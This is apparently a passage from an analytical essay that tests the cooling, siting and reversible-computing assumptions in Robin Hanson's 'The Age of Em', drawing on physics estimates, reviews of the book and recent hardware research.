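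The ice increases cooling capacity much less in an em city than in an ordinary building. *Ice flows* (Building, 1998), an article about cooling a building with pumped slush, reports that pipes could be 60 percent smaller than usual. Chilled water in an ordinary air-conditioning system warms by perhaps 6 degrees and carries about 25 kilojoules per kilogram, so adding 30 percent ice multiplies its capacity by five. In an em city, where the water warms by 100 degrees, the same ice adds only 24 percent. Freezing air can make the ice in winter without a refrigerator. At other times, a refrigerator would need power and release still more heat outside, so the city would use extra energy to save space in its pipes.

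Letting the water boil would absorb much more heat. Turning a kilogram of water at 100 °C into steam absorbs another 2,257 kilojoules, more than five times what the water absorbs in warming from 0 °C. But steam at atmospheric pressure takes up about 1,600 times as much room as water, which is a serious drawback in a city already full of pipes.

Heating the cooling water almost to boiling also has a drawback, because the last computers the water passes must be hotter than the water. Landauer's limit is 24 percent higher at 373 K than at 300 K, so only the hardware near the inlets keeps the small benefit of erasing bits in the cold.

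A cold site also has to stay cold as the city heats it. If the city's hot water can warm the surrounding sea by at most one degree, a 2-terawatt city has to mix it with about 490,000 cubic metres of fresh seawater every second. A 200-terawatt city would need 49 million, more than the roughly 30 million that the Gulf Stream carries past Florida. Hanson's condition that there be "big reservoirs" of cool fluid is therefore hard to meet. A sheltered fjord would be a poor choice unless pipes carried the hot water far out to sea, and a somewhat warmer coast with a strong current might be better.

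### Where the entropy ends up

The temperature of the surroundings also matters because Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. Hanson and two physicists examined this effect in an argument about aliens. In 2017, Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic suggested that advanced civilisations might be lying dormant until the universe cools, because a joule saved for the distant future could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

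Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, answered that a civilisation has nothing to gain by waiting while it still has ordered resources to use. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. If a civilisation has two large tanks of water, one hot and one cold, it can run a heat engine between them and use the work to erase bits, pushing the entropy into the colder tank. This can continue until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits depends only on how far from equilibrium the tanks were at the start, and the temperature of outer space has no effect on it. (In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, his blog post about the paper, Hanson adds that aliens would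 still save negentropy by computing slowly, as ems do, but should start at once.)

Waiting does pay in one case. When a civilisation has exhausted its own resources and must release entropy into surroundings that it does not control, colder surroundings allow more erasures. An em city that pours its heat into the sea is in much the same position, except that it can look for a colder place instead of a colder time. For an object with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, in surroundings at a lower temperature T, Bennett and colleagues calculate that the most bits one can erase by letting it cool is

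N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

For water at 373 K, the part in the second brackets is 0.052 beside a sea at 275 K and 0.023 beside a sea at 303 K. The same tank of hot water could therefore power about 2.2 times as many erasures at the colder site. In practice, the city could run heat engines on its outflow to recover a modest part of the energy it used. A perfect engine would recover about 15 percent of the heat absorbed by water warmed from 0 °C to 100 °C, or 10 percent if the water had started at 30 °C, and real engines would recover less.

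In the long run, the heat has to leave the Earth. One reader of the pipes post argued that plumbing would not be a lasting solution, because a growing economy would soon fill the planet with computers, and cooling would then be limited by how fast the Earth can radiate heat. This limit would not be a problem at first. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount, so a 200-terawatt city would warm it by about 0.1 degrees, ignoring climate feedbacks.

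But Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. If its heat output doubled every three weeks, it would grow from 200 terawatts to more than 200,000 in ten doublings, or about seven months. That is well above what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and no cold sites would be left. Hanson suggests that the em era might last a year or two, so ems could reach this limit before the era ended unless they found ways to produce far more with each joule.

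### Where data centres are being built

Builders of data centres already weigh cold against other advantages, and it is seldom decisive. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that the main corridors of construction have plentiful renewable energy, mature grids and fibre networks, stable policy, and climates that help with cooling. Microsoft and Oracle mostly follow regulation and tax incentives, while Google and Meta favour renewable energy and good connections. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a siting model that covers 149 countries, considers cooling alongside electricity, water, land and access to submarine cables.

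Data centres do cluster, as Hanson would expect. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026) cites estimates that about 60 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity, meaning the largest data centres, is in twenty metropolitan or state-level markets. But the biggest clusters are not in especially cold places. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025) models PJM, the grid for much of the eastern United States. In its high-demand case for 2040, the Dominion zone in Virginia has 32.5 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 2 to 5 gigawatts now. The colder ComEd zone around Chicago has 5.9 gigawatts in the same case. The reasons given for Virginia's lead include abundant energy and strong transmission lines.

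Cooling can take up to 40 percent of a data centre's electricity, according to Chamayou. Even in cold weather, a data centre needs working machinery to carry the heat out. In late November 2025, the air conditioning failed at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, and the temperature inside climbed towards 49 °C, halting trading in oil, gold and share-index futures.

An em city would benefit more from cold water than today's data centres do, because energy and cooling would make up half of its costs. Norway, where Hanson speculated that the first em city might emerge, has cold seas and plenty of hydropower, but its hydroelectric plants produce about 16 gigawatts on average. A 2-terawatt city would need more than a hundred times as much.

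## What reviewers said, and how the computing forecast stands

Most reviewers of *The Age of Em* wrote about ems' minds, wages and morals. None of the eight reviewers discussed most fully below mentions reversible computing or checks the claims about cooling. The eight are Ronald Bailey, Scott Alexander, John Walker, Lance Fortnow, Anders Sandberg, J. Storrs Hall, Peter McCluskey and Bryan Caplan.

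Bailey's review in Reason repeats Hanson's description of cold sites and hot interiors, and adds that the cities would have no space to waste on humans. He doesn't ask whether any of this would work. Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, writes in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016) that the scenario "violates no known law of science", but he mentions cooling only as one of the things that faster ems must pay more for.

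Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, teases Hanson in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* for his "loving descriptions of the sorts of pipes that will cool future buildings". He accepts the "giant superdense cities" but gives his own reason for them. If the number of ems doubles every day, only prefabricated modules could be assembled fast enough to house them. This explains the speed of construction better than the density of the cities. He also notes that an hour's flight would take a kilo-em about 40 subjective days, so ems would seldom travel between cities.

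Hanson's readers objected that an em can travel as data. One guessed that an em might fill a couple of exabytes and take hours to send. Another replied that a transfer lasting 1,000 hours on one optical fibre would take six minutes on 10,000. A kilo-em would still miss about four subjective days in those six minutes, so ems would have some reason to stay in one city even with fast data links.

Several reviewers had the background to check Hanson's physics. Fortnow is a complexity theorist, but his review, *Robin Hanson's Ems* (Computational Complexity, 2016), is mostly about consciousness and how rational ems would be. Sandberg later co-wrote the paper about dormant aliens, but his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* is about forecasting method. McCluskey, who blogs about investing and futurism, advises readers put off by the physics section to skip to the chapter on labour and come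 back later.

The physicist Richard Jones was much more hostile. Hanson writes in *Age of Em Criticism*, his reply to reviewers, that Jones "criticizes just about everything but my physics". Jones's main complaint is that mind uploading will not be possible any time soon. It is mildly encouraging that a physicist who disliked the book did not criticize its physics, but this doesn't mean he checked it.

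The website of *The Age of Em* also quotes three reviewers. Jess Riedel, the physicist who later wrote with Hanson and Bennett about erasure, praises the prose. Gerard de Valence, who writes about the construction industry, calls the book one of the strangest he has read. Steven Poole of the *Guardian* calls the em world a "hellish cyberworld" with some "brilliantly weird extrapolations".

Alexander's commenters came closest to testing the energy claims. One guessed that a supercomputer of 2066 might run a single em on 10 megawatts, probably at a tenth of human speed, and that hardware might then get much cheaper without using less power. Ten billion such ems would need 100,000 terawatts, which is most of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Another commenter answered that brains are easy to divide among many processors, so the important factors are the size of the parts, their power use and how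 fast heat can be removed. That answer is close to Hanson's own view and shows how much his city depends on efficient hardware.

### Objections that would change the city

Some criticisms unrelated to cooling would still affect where ems live, and the most important is about wages. According to Hanson's reply, the economist Peter St Onge thinks running an em would cost so little that wages could never fall to that level, however many workers there were.

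Hall, who has written a book on nanotechnology, makes a related calculation in one of his 2016 blog posts that appear alongside *The coming AI phase change* (2016). He imagines human brains kept in vats and living in virtual reality. At 100 watts each, they would use 24 cents of electricity a day, or less than $100 a year. The average American's output is worth nearly 500 times as much, and Hall doubts that competition could push the value of a talented worker's output down to the cost of the electricity.

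If they are right, cold sites lose most of their appeal. Cold water might cut an em's living costs by about 6 percent. If wages are 50 percent above living costs, as McCluskey thinks Hanson has in mind, the saving is 4 percent of the wage. If wages are four times living costs, the top of Hanson's range, the saving is 1.5 percent. At 500 times, it is about 0.01 percent, and an employer would then care much more about a good network connection or a friendly government.

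Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, disputes the growth rate instead. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he argues that hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, natural resources and location, would stop an economy from doubling every month. A city on a cold coast with an intake the size of a large river would face all three. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate.

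But slower growth would help with the heat. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. At twice that rate, ten doublings would take about 75 years, giving ems decades to find better hardware before they ran out of cold places. If the economy doubled every three weeks, ten doublings would take seven months.

Alexander's main objection is that AI will arrive before ems. Hanson had extrapolated from AI researchers' informal estimates of their own progress and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least 400 years away, which now looks far too long. If Alexander is right, there may never be a city of ems, but there could still be cities of computers, because Hanson's arguments about pipes apply to any large mass of hot hardware. The 15 km limit on a city's width, however, applies only to sped-up human minds that want to meet with each other.

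### Detail and probability

Sandberg's worry applies to the whole book. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid and persuasive but less likely, because one more thing has to come true. Psychologists call the failure to notice this the conjunction fallacy. Professional scenario writers usually produce several scenarios so that readers don't mistake any one of them for a forecast, but Hanson produced only one, in great detail.

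In the passage Sandberg quotes, Hanson puts the chance of the exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". But he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall. If the analysis would be useless without those assumptions, these figures suggest he gives the assumptions roughly a one-in-three chance.

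Hanson's one-in-a-thousand figure is the chance that his forecast is completely accurate, as Fitch says in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Fortnow misread it as Hanson's odds for the em world itself, and adds that he would put them much lower. A commenter then asked why anyone would write a complicated book about a world with a 0.1 percent chance of happening.

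The city prediction holds only if typical ems are fast, they gain from crowding, their computers are reversible, energy and cooling are a large part of their costs, and cold water is worth relocating for. If each of these had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, all five would come true about a third of the time. Some could also fail while others hold. For instance, ems could crowd together on ordinary computers, or run reversible ones in a warm place such as Texas.

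Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically change the outcome. For the dense city, the best candidate is probably a change in em speed, since ems running at human speed could hold meetings across most of the planet. For the cold site, it is a change in the wage level.

### Will chips reach Landauer's limit by 2035?

The forecast of reversible computers has a date, so it is easier to test. In *Slowing Computer Gains*, Hanson expected the computer industry to pass through a series of difficult changes. It was already learning to divide programs among many processors. Within a decade it would have to stack circuits in layers. The last change, around 2035, would be the switch to reversible designs when gate operations reached Landauer's limit. (Near the end of the same post he puts it at about 2030.)

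Conventional chips are very unlikely to reach Landauer's limit by 2035. According to Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a modern chip's switching energy is still about a million times that limit. Closing the gap in time would require halving the energy 20 times in about nine years, or once every five and a half months.

Transistors also have a practical energy floor well above Landauer's limit, as *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path* (Frank 2022) explains. At room temperature, the limit is about 0.018 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). A transistor's gate is the electrode that turns it on and off. If the energy on the smallest possible gate falls below 1 or 2 electronvolts, thermal noise starts to disturb the transistor and it leaks current. The industry's 2015 roadmap therefore levelled off at about 2 electronvolts.

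A working circuit needs far more than this minimum, because each signal has to drive more than one tiny gate. Frank lists the reasons:

- Fast logic uses transistors 10 to 20 times the minimum width.
- Unwanted capacitance in the transistors doubles the energy.
- Each input usually feeds about two transistors.
- Each output usually goes to about three other gates.
- The wires double the energy again.

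The product of these is between 240 and 480. The figures in the 2015 roadmap implied a slightly larger factor, between 375 and 600. Multiplying 2 electronvolts by about 500 gives about 1,000 electronvolts (1 keV) per signal, roughly 56,000 times Landauer's limit. If Thornton's round figure is about right, conventional chips have roughly four more halvings before they reach Frank's floor.

Frank's floor depends on how engineers design circuits, so it is less certain than a law of physics. A better layout might get below 1 keV. But even the 2 electronvolts for a single gate is more than 100 times Landauer's limit, so better wiring alone would not be enough to meet the 2035 date.

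### A different reason to recover energy

Hanson's forecast of reversible computers could still be right even though its date is wrong. He expected the industry to switch when it hit Landauer's limit. Frank's argument implies that the industry will have a reason to switch once conventional chips stop improving, which happens much sooner. According to a 2017 article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, there was little reason to take on something as hard as reversible computing while ordinary chips kept improving.

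The energy involved is also different. An ordinary circuit turns about ½CV² into heat each time it charges a wire, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the supply voltage. Adiabatic operation reduces this to (RC/T)CV², where R is the resistance and T the time taken. If T is 100 times RC, the loss is a hundredth of CV², a fiftieth of the ordinary circuit's. Both losses are far larger than Landauer's limit.

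Younis had already argued that such circuits need reversible logic. Thornton adds that a circuit that breaks this rule by discarding a bit loses about CV², far more than kT ln 2. In the example above, 100 gates that recover their charge together lose about as much as one gate that doesn't, so one non-recovering gate in every hundred roughly doubles the heat. Reversible logic therefore becomes worthwhile, in Thornton's words, "six orders of magnitude sooner" than Landauer's limit would suggest.

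Frank estimates that fully adiabatic silicon circuits can use as little as a few attojoules, or tens of electronvolts. A circuit using 20 electronvolts would be at a fiftieth of Frank's practical floor but still use more than 1,000 times Landauer's limit.

This means erasing bits would take ems more energy than Hanson assumed. On silicon hardware, erasing each bit at the end of a reversing period would use about as much energy as an ordinary switching event. Ems would therefore have a stronger reason to erase rarely and keep careful track of their messages.

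Leakage limits how much energy slow switching can save. Frank finds that the lowest achievable energy is proportional to the square root of the leakage current, so cutting the energy tenfold requires transistors that leak a hundredth as much.

### Working chips and simulations

There has been real progress on reversible hardware, but most of the impressive energy figures come from calculations.

| Technology | Built | Calculated or simulated |
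|---|---|---|
| Adiabatic silicon | About a dozen programmes made test chips, many of which worked as expected | Frank's estimate of tens of electronvolts |
| RENESIS design tool | Open-source software, but no chip | Energy use of 40 test circuits |
| Superconducting reversible logic | Working chips, including a circuit that adds bits | Energy below Landauer's limit at 4 K, at about 10 megahertz |
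| Kinetic-inductor power supply | The superconducting layers are on sale | Enough power for some small chips at 1 gigahertz |

RENESIS, which Thornton released in August 2026, addresses the shortage of software for designing adiabatic circuits, which engineers have mostly laid out by hand. The tool converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one, checks that the two do the same thing, and then looks for versions that use less energy. On test circuits not used in its development, the optional improvement steps helped in 15 of 19 cases, with a median energy of 91 percent of the tool's default result. Because this saving is measured against the tool's own default, it does not show how the circuits compare with ordinary chips.

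Thornton doesn't expect adiabatic logic to make good general-purpose processors. He thinks it suits repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, with conventional logic handling control. Brain emulation might fit this description well, because it applies the same few rules to billions of neurons. An em's computer could then use reversible circuits for the neurons and ordinary ones for much of the rest.

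DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, asks why a dozen programmes made adiabatic test chips but none led to a product. He compares the field to an infinite loop in which investors keep funding the same idea to reach the same milestone. He blames the power supply. A reversible chip takes in about as much power as an ordinary one but returns most of it, so something has to store the returned energy and send it back every cycle. This is usually an inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field, but ordinary inductors lose too much of it. An inductor with a quality factor of 100 loses about 6 percent of its stored energy each cycle, however gently the transistors switch.

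Kinetic inductors are superconducting strips that store energy in the motion of the charge carriers, so they can be much smaller than ordinary inductors. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of them could supply 425 milliwatts to a 4-millimetre-square chip of the kind that controls quantum computers. Such a chip needs at most 165 milliwatts. A high-end AI processor would need hundreds of layers. Em hardware would run more slowly than that processor and need less power per chip, but nobody has yet built even the single-layer version.

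Vaire Computing, a company that Hannah Earley co-founded and Frank later joined, is trying to bring reversible silicon to market. An article headed *Hannah Earley* (2025) suggests that slow reversible chips might need so little cooling that engineers could pack them closer together, saving space and the time it takes to move data. This would suit the dense cities Hanson predicts, though they might need fewer cooling pipes than he expects.

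The superconducting logic has the best energy figures. Researchers at Yokohama National University have built chips and confirmed that they compute correctly. In their circuit simulations, each operation uses less energy than Landauer's limit even at 4 K, where the limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature. Refrigeration offsets much of this advantage. Frank allows 1,000 joules of refrigeration for every joule of heat released at 4 K, which he considers conservative. An operation at the 4 K limit would then use about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules in total, still about 4,000 times less than 1 keV. But the logic is slow. At 10 megahertz, a kilo-em's computer could take only ten steps in the microsecond it has to simulate a neuron firing.

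Neither kind of reversible hardware is well suited to Hanson's near-boiling water. Silicon transistors leak more when they are hot, which raises the lowest energy they can reach, so Frank recommends running them at very low temperatures. Superconducting circuits need refrigerators, which require more work when they release heat into warmer surroundings. Even a perfect refrigerator holding circuits at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, needs 2.6 joules of work to move one joule of heat into seawater at 275 K, 2.9 joules if the sea is at 303 K, and 3.8 joules if the water is almost boiling. A cold coast would therefore reduce refrigeration work by about 12 percent compared with a tropical one, but only if the water left the city lukewarm, which would require a much larger flow to carry away the same heat.
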